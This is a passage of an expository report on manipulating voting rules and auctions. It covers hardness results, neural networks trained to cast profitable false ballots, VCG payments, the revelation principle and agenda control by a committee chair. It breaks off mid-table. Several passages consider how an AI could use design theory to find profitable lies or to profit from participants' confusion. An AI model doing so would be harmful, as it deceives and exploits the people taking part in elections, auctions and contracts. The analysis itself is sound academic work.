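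An example from Davies and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Two honest voters report C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D, so A has 3 points, B has 4, C has 5 and D has none. Two manipulators want D to win and can rely on ties going their way. Both put D first, giving it 6 points. A can now take at most 3 more points, B at most 2 and C at most 1. Each manipulator must also give 2, 1 and 0 points to these three candidates, which makes 6 points across the two ballots. The manipulators therefore succeed only if the points fit the limits exactly, as they do with the ballots D, B, A, C and D, A, C, B. With many candidates, fitting two complete sets of points within the limits becomes a very hard packing problem.

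### Why worst-case hardness protects little

An NP-hardness proof shows that no known algorithm is fast on every election, but an algorithm could still be fast on almost all of them. Bartholdi and colleagues recognized this and compared their result with cryptography, where a useful code must be reliably hard to break, not just hard in the worst case. They could not prove that any voting rule is reliably hard to manipulate. They also conceded that real elections might be too small for exponential growth in computing time to matter, and that someone might find good shortcuts. Endriss calls the practical value of these results debatable, particularly when they depend on a large number of candidates.

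One such shortcut applies to single transferable vote. A manipulator can simulate the count and check in each round who would be eliminated without her vote, and who would be eliminated if she were supporting that candidate. If the answer is the same, her vote makes no difference in that round, so the search has to follow both possibilities only when the answers differ. In the worst case, an earlier version of this search needs a number of steps proportional to 1.62ᵐ for m candidates, which is over 10²⁶ for 128 candidates.

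Walsh improved the search and ran it on randomly generated elections. With 128 candidates and 128 other voters, an ordinary computer of the time took about three minutes on average to find a winning ballot or prove that there was none. With the number of voters fixed, each extra candidate increased the work by less than 1%. The search slows down much faster when candidates and voters increase together, since it took only three seconds with 64 of each. But Walsh found that the slow cases were also the ones in which a single voter had very little chance of changing the result.

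Random votes might make the search unusually easy, so Walsh also sampled from two sets of real votes. One came from ten teams of scientists ranking 32 possible trajectories for a NASA spacecraft, the other from a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. The searches were easy on both. In almost all of the millions of elections he tried, it was easy either to find a successful manipulation or to prove that none existed.

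The hardness of manipulating the Borda count matters even less. A simple method from 2008 adds manipulators one at a time. Each puts the chosen candidate first and ranks the others from lowest current score to highest. The method needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum, so the NP-hard part is deciding whether the coalition could succeed with one fewer. In the example above, it uses three manipulators when two would be enough.

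Davies and colleagues did better with a method that fills the gaps in a different order. It gives points first to the rival with the largest remaining gap per score it has yet to receive. In more than 32,000 random elections with up to 128 candidates where they could establish the true minimum, the method found it 99% of the time. It did equally well when the votes were strongly correlated.

### How often a lie pays

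These experiments cover only particular rules. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open whether a cleverly designed rule could make profitable lies so rare that nobody would bother looking for them.

Three later theorems mostly rule out this possibility, under the strong assumption that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the other voters. Social choice theorists call this impartial culture. The theorems also use a number, ε, to measure how far a rule is from one that nobody can manipulate. It is the smallest fraction of profiles at which the winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or another exception to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such as a rule with only two possible winners. A rule that picks Voter 1's favorite in all but a handful of profiles has a tiny ε and may have very few profitable lies.

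Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) proved the first theorem in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, after publishing a preliminary version in 2008. They considered a crude manipulator, a randomly chosen voter who replaces her ranking with a random one, and found a lower limit on her chance of getting a better result. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) extended the result to four or more candidates in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, provided that the rule is neutral, meaning it treats all candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011) removed that condition in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. In both extensions, the voter shuffles only four neighbouring candidates on her ballot. The table gives the limits for n voters and m candidates, where C and C′ are constants.

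| Theorem | Candidates | Rules covered | Chance that a random lie pays is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | any | Cε⁶/n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | neutral | C′ε²/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | neutral | ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | any | ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸m¹⁶⁷) |

The proof for three candidates uses the link with Arrow's theorem. Friedgut and colleagues first showed that if random lies rarely benefit voters under a voting rule, the rule's choice between two candidates hardly depends on where voters rank the third. They then used such a rule to build a group ranking that satisfies Arrow's independence condition exactly and seldom produces a cycle (a above b, b above c, c above a). Earlier versions of Arrow's theorem imply that any such ranking must either be close to a dictatorship or nearly always put the same candidate at the top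 or the bottom.

Isaksson and colleagues used a geometric argument instead. They treated each profile as a point, connected profiles that differ in one voter's ballot, and divided the points into regions by winner. Where three regions meet, the ordinary Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees a manipulable profile nearby. Most of their proof shows that there are many such meeting places.

The limits are too loose to be useful as estimates for any real committee. Mossel and Rácz also give a lower limit for the share of profiles that are manipulable, and with three voters and three candidates it comes to less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. The true share on Bonanno's committee is one in six. Mossel and Rácz state that their limits are far from exact and that they didn't try to improve them. They cared about the form of the limits, which shows that the chance of a profitable lie shrinks no faster than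 a power of n and m. So no rule that stays well away from the exceptions can make profitable lies exponentially rare under impartial culture.

That weakens the case for hardness as a defence, but Friedgut and colleagues listed reasons not to give up on it. One was that their result covered only neutral rules, a restriction Mossel and Rácz have since removed. Real votes are also not uniformly distributed, and no theorem of this kind could hold for every distribution, because some distributions give weight only to a rule's non-manipulable profiles. The successful manipulations might also come from a small minority of voters, while the rest have no profitable lie or can't find one.

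### How many voters it takes

Friedgut and colleagues point out that under plurality with n voters, the share of profiles in which any one voter can gain from a false ballot shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is because her vote matters only when the leading candidates are tied or nearly tied. Manipulating a large election therefore usually takes a coalition.

The size a coalition needs to change the winner also depends on √n, where n is the number of voters. If 10,000 people choose at random between two candidates, the gap between the totals is typically around 100 votes, the square root of 10,000. A coalition of ten can rarely close that gap, while a coalition of a thousand nearly always can. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved this more generally for rules that award points by a candidate's position on each ballot, and Xia and Conitzer extended the result to almost all common rules. As the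 electorate grows, coalitions much smaller than √n almost never change the winner, and coalitions much larger than √n can almost always elect whomever they like. For a million voters, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the electorate.

For coalitions in between, of c√n voters, *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proves that the chance of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c increases. Smooth transitions usually accompany easy problems, whereas in problems such as satisfiability, the hardest cases tend to cluster where the answer changes abruptly from yes to no. Mossel and colleagues therefore take the smooth transition as a sign, though not a proof, that manipulation is easy in practice even for coalitions of the critical size. Walsh's experiments fit this view. Coalitions of about √n voters who all cast the same ballot could elect a randomly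 chosen candidate about half the time, and the hardest searches involved smaller coalitions that had little chance of success anyway.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of candidates, a rule that treats all voters equally, and votes drawn independently from a single distribution that gives every ranking some chance of appearing. It also assumes that every candidate keeps a real chance of winning however large the electorate becomes. That last condition excludes elections with a clear favourite. If 55% of a large population prefers one of two candidates, that candidate's lead grows in proportion to n, and a coalition of √n voters soon becomes too small to change the result.

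### Manipulating with partial information

Everything so far assumes that the manipulator knows the other ballots exactly. Bartholdi and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately. It is cautious when the goal is to protect elections, because a defence that holds against a fully informed voter also holds against one who knows less. But the results showing that manipulation is easy rely on the same assumption, and manipulation may be harder for a voter who doesn't know the other ballots.

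Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well a voter can manipulate an election with limited information. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks to vote in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. They chose committee-sized elections because one voter can rarely affect a large one. They used networks of 26 sizes because they considered a voting rule harder to manipulate if only larger networks could learn to do it.

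Each network received one voter's utilities, numbers that state how much she likes each candidate, and one summary of how the electorate felt. There were six kinds of summary:

- how many voters ranked each candidate first (the plurality scores)
- the order of the candidates by first places, without the numbers
- the margin by which each candidate beat or lost to each other candidate (the margin matrix)
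- who beat whom, without the margins (the majority matrix)
- who beat whom, with the margins ranked from smallest to largest
- who would win if everyone voted honestly

The network then gave a probability to every possible ranking, and Holliday and colleagues submitted the most probable one. During training they knew the full profile, so they could calculate which ballots were best and adjust the network to favour them. In the test elections, the network had only the summary.

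The researchers measured success as the gain in expected utility over an honest vote, divided by the difference between the voter's utilities for her favourite and least favourite candidates. A score of 0.1 meant that lying gained her a tenth of the most she could gain. Scores could be negative, because a misjudged lie can leave her worse off. For comparison, they calculated the score of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always submits the ballot that serves her best.

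The elections came from three models. In the uniform model, every utility is an independent random number. In the Mallows model, the voters' rankings cluster around a common ranking. In the spatial model, voters and candidates are points on a plane, and voters prefer nearer candidates. Networks gained most in the uniform model and least in the spatial one.

| Voting method | How it picks a winner | How the networks did |
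|---|---|---|
| Plurality | most first places | large gains |
| Borda | most points for position | large gains, often with small networks |
| Black's | whoever beats all others head to head, or the Borda winner if nobody does | shares some of Borda's weakness |
| Instant runoff | repeated elimination of whoever has fewest first places | small gains, far below the ideal manipulator's |
| Minimax | smallest worst defeat | small gains, none in the spatial model |
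| Split Cycle | removes the weakest defeat in each majority cycle, then elects the undefeated | small gains, none in the spatial model |
| Nanson | repeated elimination of everyone with a below-average Borda score | gains in the uniform and Mallows models, none in the spatial model |
| Stable Voting | chooses among the Split Cycle winners by comparing margins | barely any gain with 11 voters, more with 10 |

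In the uniform and Mallows models, large enough networks learned to profit from lying under all eight methods when they knew only the majority matrix, which shows which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. Knowing the full margins helped little more, except under Borda and Black's. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates, they let networks manipulate plurality and perhaps, very slightly, Borda, but no other method.

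Borda's arithmetic suggests why it is so easy to exploit, though Holliday and colleagues don't offer an explanation. A candidate's Borda score is the number of times voters rank it above another candidate, so the margin matrix determines every score exactly, and the majority matrix roughly shows who is ahead. A voter can also change a rival's score substantially. In a six-candidate election, moving a rival from second place to last takes four points from it, and moving a rival down never helps it. She needs to identify the main threat and rank it low, and the false ballot will often work even if she is slightly wrong about the scores.

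Instant runoff offers no such all-purpose trick. An ideal manipulator, which sees every ballot, did better against it than against some of the other methods, but the networks achieved little of that gain. The earlier example suggests why. The eighteenth voter had to know that B and C were tied on first places and that B's supporters preferred A to C. First-place counts show the tie but not the second preferences. If B's supporters had preferred C to A, the counts would have been the same, and her false ballot would have elected C by 11 votes to 7. The majority matrix shows that A beats C but doesn't show the tie, and none of the six summaries contains both facts.

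Under instant runoff, a network that knew only who would win an honest election still achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, a network with the same information gained almost nothing or made the voter worse off. These two methods were the least manipulable overall, but for a different reason from instant runoff. There was less for anyone to gain under them, although the networks came closer to the ideal manipulator's score than they did under instant runoff.

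In the spatial model, even the best networks failed to gain from false ballots under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. All three methods elect the candidate who beats every other one head to head whenever there is one, and the spatial model usually produces such a candidate. Holliday and colleagues note that this can't fully explain the failure, because Stable Voting has the same property and the networks did learn to manipulate it. A voter can also sometimes lie to create a majority cycle where there was a clear winner, though such opportunities are evidently rare and hard to recognise from a summary. The networks were small and general-purpose, so a better learner might succeed.

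Nanson is also NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks still manipulated it in the other two models. This is a weak test of hardness, because there were at most six candidates and so only 720 possible rankings. The trend from three candidates to six is more informative. An ideal manipulator gained more as candidates were added, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain. Holliday and colleagues couldn't test more candidates because their networks needed a separate output for every ranking. They suggest reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, as a way around this.

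### What the manipulator still has to find out

This literature supplies a procedure for finding a lie better than it supplies the other requirements. For small elections the procedure is exhaustive search, which any programmer could write without reading the papers. For larger ones there are published algorithms, several of them only a few lines long. The networks learned without those algorithms, from randomly generated elections with no data about people, so keeping human text out of their training would have made no difference.

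The networks did need a description of the institution. Holliday and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of voting method, number of voters and number of candidates, and gave it an accurate summary of everyone's true preferences. On a real committee, the manipulator has to get that summary from a straw poll, past votes or her own predictions. The majority matrix result makes this easier, since she needs only the direction of each majority and not the ballots.

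She would also have to guess who else is lying. In these experiments one voter lies and the others are honest, and Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone votes strategically. Economists have run Borda elections with human voters, who can try to outguess one another. Coalitions face further problems that no algorithm solves. The two manipulators in the Borda example had to cast different ballots, so they had to agree on a plan and trust each other to follow it. In an electorate of a million, about a thousand people would have to do the same.

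## Auctions and rules that make honesty pay

A voter who ranks a rival candidate dishonestly low loses nothing unless the lie leads to a result the voter likes less. An organiser who can collect money can discourage such lies by charging people for the effect their reported preferences have on everyone else. With the right charges, honesty becomes a dominant strategy even when there are many possible outcomes and no dictator.

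This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that participants could have any ranking of the outcomes. When money changes hands, an outcome consists of a decision and a list of payments, and some rankings are implausible. For example, nobody would rather pay $10 than $5 for the same painting. Economists usually make a stronger assumption, called quasi-linear preferences: a participant's utility is the value of the decision to her, in money, minus what she pays. This means the amount she would pay for a decision doesn't depend on how rich she is.

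According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists before 1970 generally believed that people would always understate what a public good such as a bridge was worth to them, in order to pay less. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then found payments that, under quasi-linear preferences, make honesty a dominant strategy and lead the group to the decision with the greatest total value. The simplest example is the sale of a single item.

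### Second-price and first-price auctions

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and she pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 2, 6, 4 and 1, the bidder who offered 6 wins and pays 4. The economist William Vickrey proposed this auction in 1961, but stamp sellers had used it as early as 1893 (Li 2024, *Designing Simple Mechanisms*).

To prove that honest bidding is a dominant strategy, suppose the item is worth v to you and the highest bid from anyone else is p.

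- If v is above p, an honest bid wins and gains you v − p. Any other bid above p gains the same, because you still pay p. A bid below p loses the item and gains nothing.
- If v is below p, an honest bid loses and gains nothing. So does any other bid below p. A bid above p wins the item for more than it is worth to you.

If v equals p, you gain nothing either way. So no bid does better than v, whatever the others bid. Your bid affects whether you win, but not the price you pay if you do.

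In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. An honest bid can then never gain anything, so bidders offer less than the item is worth to them. How much less depends on the competition. Suppose there are n bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and everyone else bids (n − 1)/n times her value. If you bid b, you beat a given rival when her value is below nb/(n − 1), so you beat all n − 1 of them with probability (nb/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹. Your expected gain is

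(v − b) × (nb/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, so your best bid is b = (n − 1)v/n. The others are already using this formula, so nobody has a reason to change. This is an equilibrium, meaning that everyone's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. With two bidders, one whose value is 0.8 bids 0.4, wins 80% of the time and has an expected gain of 0.32. With ten bidders, she would bid 0.72.

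To make this calculation, a first-price bidder has to know how many rivals she has and what they are likely to bid. If the bidder with a value of 0.8 learned that her only rival had bid 0.1, she could win for just over 0.1 instead of paying 0.4. In a second-price auction, none of this information would help her. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, counts this among the benefits of dominant strategies, because nobody wastes effort on spying.

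The lower bids in a first-price auction don't reduce the seller's average revenue. Under second-price rules, the bidder with a value of 0.8 wins when her rival's value is below 0.8, and she then pays 0.4 on average, the same as under first-price rules. Roger Myerson proved a general version of this result in 1981 for risk-neutral bidders with independent values. The same bidder wins in both auctions, since everyone in the first-price auction shades her bid by the same fraction.

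### The revelation principle

An auctioneer can turn a first-price auction into one with honest reports by giving each of two bidders a program that asks for her value and then bids half of it. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 could report 0.6, but the program would then bid 0.3 for her. She could have bid 0.3 herself in the original auction, where 0.4 was better, so she does best to tell the program the truth.

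The revelation principle generalises this to every mechanism. Economists call a participant's private information, such as her value for the item, her type. In a direct mechanism, each participant just reports her type. By this principle, any equilibrium of any mechanism has a corresponding direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and produces the same outcomes.

To prove it, let m(t) be the message that a participant of type t sends in the original equilibrium. The new mechanism asks participants for their types, converts each reported type t′ into the message m(t′), and applies the old rules to those messages. If someone of type t could gain by reporting t′ when the others are honest, she could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t). But m(t) was already her best message, so she can't gain by lying. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain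 in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that anyone with a reason to lie to the new mechanism would have had a reason to lie to himself in the old one.

Under this principle, theorists need to examine only direct mechanisms with honest reports to find out whether any procedure could achieve some goal in equilibrium. If none of those mechanisms can achieve it, no other procedure can, including sealed bids and repeated rounds of negotiation.

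The revelation principle doesn't make a real institution safe from strategic behaviour, because it only moves the strategy into the program that bids for each participant. A program that halves the reported value bids correctly when there are two bidders with uniform values. If a third bidder joins and the programs still halve, a bidder with a value of 0.6 does best to report 0.8, because her best bid against two rivals is 0.4.

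### Incentive-compatibility constraints

A direct mechanism is incentive-compatible if no type gains by posing as another. Let U(t′ | t) be the expected utility of a participant whose true type is t and who reports t′, when the others are honest. The mechanism must satisfy

U(t | t) ≥ U(t′ | t)

for every participant, every true type t and every false report t′. Each such inequality is an incentive-compatibility constraint. A participant with 100 possible types has 99 possible lies for each, which makes 9,900 constraints.

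Suppose a city buys equipment from a supplier whose cost is either $2 or $6 per unit, and only the supplier knows which. The city wants 10 units if the cost is low and 4 if it is high, and it will pay whatever cost the supplier reports. A low-cost supplier that reports honestly receives $20 for 10 units and makes no profit. If it reports $6 instead, it receives $24 for 4 units that cost it $8, a profit of $16.

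Let L be the total payment after a low report and H the payment after a high one. The constraint that stops a low-cost supplier from lying is

L − 20 ≥ H − 8.

The city must pay at least $24 after a high report, or a high-cost supplier would refuse the contract. With H = 24, L must be at least $36. Honesty therefore costs the city $16 more than the low-cost supplier's expenses. (A high-cost supplier has no reason to claim a low cost, because it would receive $36 for units that cost it $60.)

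The city can reduce this bill by ordering less from a supplier that reports a high cost. If it orders one unit instead of four, H falls to $6 and L to $24, but the city gets too few units whenever the cost really is high. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same trade-off in the regulation of monopolies whose costs the regulator can't observe. David Baron and Myerson, and separately David Sappington, used the revelation principle to work out the best regulatory scheme.

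### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

The second-price auction is a special case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which can handle any number of options. Each participant reports a value for every option, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. Each participant then pays for the loss that her presence causes the others. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* writes participant i's payment as

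pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x*),

where bⱼ(x) is the value that participant j reports for option x, and x* is the chosen option. The first term is the best total the others could have had without her, and the second is the total they actually get.

Suppose a committee of three has to choose a, b or c, and its members' true values, in dollars, are these:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
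| Voter 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 6 |

If everyone is honest, a wins. Without Voter 1, the others would choose b, which is worth 7 to them, over a, which is worth 2, so she pays the difference, $5. Without Voter 3, the others would choose b, which is worth 10 to them, over a, which is worth 9, so he pays $1. Without Voter 2, a would still win, so she pays nothing.

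Voter 2 could get b chosen by claiming that it is worth $10 to her, which would raise b's total to $13. But she would then have to pay what the others lose. In total, a is worth $11 to them and b only $3, so she would pay $8 for an option worth $7 to her.

A participant can't gain by lying here. Her utility is her true value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus a term that her own report can't affect. So she wants the option that maximises her true value plus the others' reported values, and the mechanism chooses that option if she reports honestly.

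In a single-item auction, the second-highest bidder would have won if the winner had not bid, so the winner pays that bidder's value. This is the second-price rule.

The committee has now collected $6, and it can't simply share the money among its members, because the prospect of a refund would change what they report. In other cases, the mechanism collects too little. Suppose a bridge costs $100 and is worth $50, $40 and $30 to three residents. In the version of the mechanism that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes, each resident pays the cost minus what the others say the bridge is worth to them. If all three report honestly, they pay $30, $20 and $10. The bridge is worth building because its total value is $120, but the payments fall $40 short of its cost.

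Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet solved the budget problem in 1979 by requiring only that honesty be each person's best choice on average when everyone else is honest. But some people who know their own values would rather not take part in their mechanism. A government can make taxpayers take part, so this is mainly a problem in voluntary deals such as the sale of a piano, where the seller can usually walk away.

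### The limit on bargaining

Erika, the piano seller from the first section, values her piano at w, and the buyer values it at v. VCG payments would make both of them honest. When they traded, the buyer would pay w, the lowest value he could have reported and still got the piano, and Erika would receive v. Somebody else would have to contribute the difference, v − w. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that contribution averages 1/6 per meeting, including meetings with no trade.

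Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that there is no cheaper way. Their theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the two intervals overlap. Both traders are neutral about risk and have quasi-linear preferences. No mechanism can then meet all of these conditions:

- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- Neither trader, knowing his or her own value, expects to lose by taking part.
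- The item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer, and never when it is worth less.
- Nobody outside the deal contributes money.

By the revelation principle, the theorem covers the equilibria of every voluntary bargaining procedure, however elaborate.

In the first section, Erika and the buyer each named a price and traded at the midpoint if his was higher. If w is the piano's value to her, v is its value to him, and both are uniformly distributed, this game has an equilibrium in which she asks for 2w/3 + 1/4 and he offers 2v/3 + 1/12, over the range where they might trade. If the piano is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, she asks for about 0.52, he offers about 0.48, and they miss a deal that could have benefited both. They trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least 1/4. Even so, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can achieve larger average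 gains without a subsidy. By direct calculation, the traders realise about 84% of the gains that honest traders with full information could have made.

A direct mechanism can remove the misreporting without recovering the lost trades. Both traders report their values, v and w, and a sale takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + w + 0.5)/3. Both traders can then be honest, but the rule prevents the same trades that their exaggeration used to prevent.

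The theorem's conclusion can fail when its assumptions don't hold. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with equal probability. A fixed price of 2 makes trade efficient here, because it lies between the two values whenever trade is worthwhile. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption of quasi-linear utility and finds cases where efficient trade is possible. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can keep losses to at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

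### Design theory as a guide to exploitation

To protect itself, the city had to identify the lie a low-cost supplier would tell and calculate the profit from it, which is the same calculation a dishonest supplier would make. If the city ignores the constraint L − 20 ≥ H − 8, its contract falls short of it by $16, which is the supplier's profit from lying. More generally, anyone who knows a mechanism's rules and the likely reports can find the most profitable lie by testing every constraint and seeing which one fails by the most. An AI trained only on mathematics could do this for any precisely described mechanism.

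Google's advertising auction is a real example of a missing constraint, because its format, the generalised second-price auction, isn't strategyproof. Li recounts that Google nevertheless claimed the auction spared advertisers the feeling of having paid too much, and credited Nobel Prize-winning theory for this. In the auction's simplest form, the highest bidder gets the best position on the page, the second-highest gets the next best, and so on, and each pays the next-highest bid for every click.

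Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks and the second gets 80, and a click is worth $10, $8 and $2 to three advertisers. If all bid honestly, the first advertiser pays the next-highest bid, $8 a click, and makes $200. If she bids $5 instead, she drops to second place, pays $2 a click and makes $640. With a single position, this would be an ordinary second-price auction, and she couldn't gain this way because there would be no second place to drop to. With two positions, honest bidding also requires that nobody prefer to move down, and this pricing rule doesn't ensure that. VCG payments do, by charging the first advertiser $320 in total for the top position. That leaves her $680, which is more than the $640 she would make in second place.

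The program that matches American medical graduates to hospitals made a similar false claim about an earlier version of its algorithm. Li believes both organisations were simply mistaken. Someone who knew the theory could have found the weakness in either system while its operators were telling participants it had none.

*Aggregation* describes a class in which students graded one another's work and earned points for the accuracy of their grades. Jason Hartline and colleagues found that under one scoring rule, a student who gave everyone 80% without reading carefully could earn an accuracy score of 96%. The designers had to add the requirement that careful grading earn a noticeably higher score than always guessing the average, and then search for a scoring rule that met it.

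The operator of an institution can exploit the theory too, because incentive constraints don't prevent a rule from favouring the operator. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller refuses any bid below 0.5. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy, and the seller's expected revenue rises from 1/3 to 5/12. But a quarter of the time both values are below 0.5 and nobody gets the item, even though both bidders would have paid something for it.

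The theory is much less useful for finding weaknesses the constraints don't cover. Each constraint compares one participant's honest report with her possible lies under fixed rules. Li notes that the usual model assumes one participant can't send another money after the mechanism ends, or throw a brick through his window. The standard constraints also don't cover collusion, false identities or dishonest auctioneers, so a designer who has checked all 9,900 constraints for a participant may still have missed the easiest way to cheat.

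The constraints also ensure only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that the split-the-difference game has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best achievable result to no gains from trade. Erika can't tell from the theory which one her buyer has in mind. A separate body of work, implementation theory, covers mechanisms in which every equilibrium is good.

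In a strategyproof mechanism, no one can gain by lying. A bidder who studies the second-price auction, for example, learns that she should bid honestly. Knowing the theory makes misreporting less likely in such cases, because many people who don't know it lie even when they have nothing to gain.

### Obviously strategyproof mechanisms

A reform made the medical match strategyproof for applicants in almost all cases. Simulations suggest that only about one applicant in 10,000 could gain by misreporting, and the program tells applicants to rank jobs in their true order. Yet Li cites a survey in which 17% said they had submitted a false ranking. In an experiment that used real money, 23% of recent match participants submitted one. Some applicants to degree programmes in Israel and Hungary even ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one.

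Auctions show the same problem. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and she pays the price at which the last rival quit. Choosing when to quit is equivalent to choosing a bid in a second-price auction, so theory predicts the same behaviour in both. John Kagel and colleagues tested this in 1987 by giving each person a known value for an imaginary prize and paying the winner the difference between her value and the price. If everyone bids honestly, the final price equals the second-highest value. This happened in 76% of ascending auctions but in no more than 20% of second-price auctions, where people still made large mistakes after 30 rounds.

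Li's explanation is that honest bidding in a second-price auction looks risky unless you compare your options against each possible rival bid. Suppose the item is worth $10 to you. Bidding $11 might win it for $5, and bidding $10 might lose, so you have to notice that whenever $11 wins at $5, $10 would have won at $5 too. In an ascending auction that has reached $7, quitting is certain to get you nothing, while staying until $10 gets you nothing at worst. You can see that staying is better without working out what anyone else will do.

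Li made this idea precise by defining a strategy as obviously dominant if, at the first point where it and any alternative call for different actions, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if honesty is obviously dominant for every participant. Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those a person can recognise as dominant without comparing cases. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) includes a proof that a broader family of ascending auctions, in which bidders can hold bundles of items, is also obviously strategyproof.

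Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Each group played either sealed-bid or ascending auctions. In the first five rounds, the sealed-bid price was off by $8.04 on average, compared with $3.19 in the ascending auction. In the next five rounds, the errors fell to $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large compared with the roughly $4 that an honest winner could expect to make.

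Li found a similar gap when people chose prizes in order of priority. When they took turns picking from the remaining prizes, 7% of games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with 36% when they submitted complete rankings in advance. Both procedures are strategyproof, but only taking turns is obviously strategyproof. Other researchers have suggested that fear of disappointment, rather than confusion, may explain some of these false rankings.

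Designers can't always achieve obvious strategyproofness, and some games that meet the definition are still hard to play. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) shows that it is generally impossible in matching systems like the medical one. Chess shows how a game can meet the definition and still be hard. If White can force a win from some position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is a win and no alternative can do better. Strong players still miss such strategies, because finding them means planning many moves ahead. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan therefore proposed stricter definitions that limit how far ahead a participant must plan. An ascending auction meets a version that requires planning only one step ahead.

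An AI that knew only the dominance proof would expect people to bid honestly in a second-price auction, and it would have predicted the wrong price in at least 80% of Kagel's auctions. As a bidder, it would lose nothing from this mistake, because honest bidding is its best strategy however the others bid. As the seller, it might miss a chance to profit from bidders' mistakes. In a more complicated sealed-bid auction that Li tested, mistakes raised prices on average. Two other economists, Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak, have argued that a designer can sometimes profit from rules that confuse participants.

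Exploiting confusion in this way requires knowledge of how people reason, some of which is available in mathematical form. The definition of obvious dominance uses only strategies and outcomes, so it could easily appear in a mathematics corpus, along with the theorem about who can recognise a dominant strategy. A system could infer from these which auctions people are likely to misplay. It would need experimental data, or a model of human behaviour, to predict whether they will bid too much or too little.

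## Changing the agenda, the participants or the operator

A strategyproof rule guards against participants misreporting their preferences when the list of options is fixed and the operator follows the rule. It may not protect against someone who can choose the options, take part under several names or run the procedure herself.

### The order of votes

Suppose a committee of three has to choose between A, B and C. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, Voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and Voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The chair puts two options to a vote, and the winner then faces the third.

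| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option introduced last always wins if everyone votes for the option they prefer at each stage. The chair can therefore pick the outcome even if they have no vote.

Voters who look ahead change the result, but the chair can adapt. If C comes last, they can see that A would lose to C but B would beat C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. Voter 1 votes for B even though A is her favourite, and B wins. A chair who wants B should therefore put B last if the voters don't look ahead, and C last if they do.

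### McKelvey's theorem

Many decisions involve several issues at once, such as a tax rate and a level of spending, so each option is a point in a space with two or more dimensions. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if each voter prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal, majority cycles in such a space almost always include every point. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to any voters with continuous utility functions, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Except in very special cases, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

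Suppose three voters are due $100 each. The chair can propose other ways to divide the $300, and keeps whatever the voters don't get.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Chair | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 | |
| Proposal 1 | $101 | $101 | $0 | $98 | Voters 1 and 2 |
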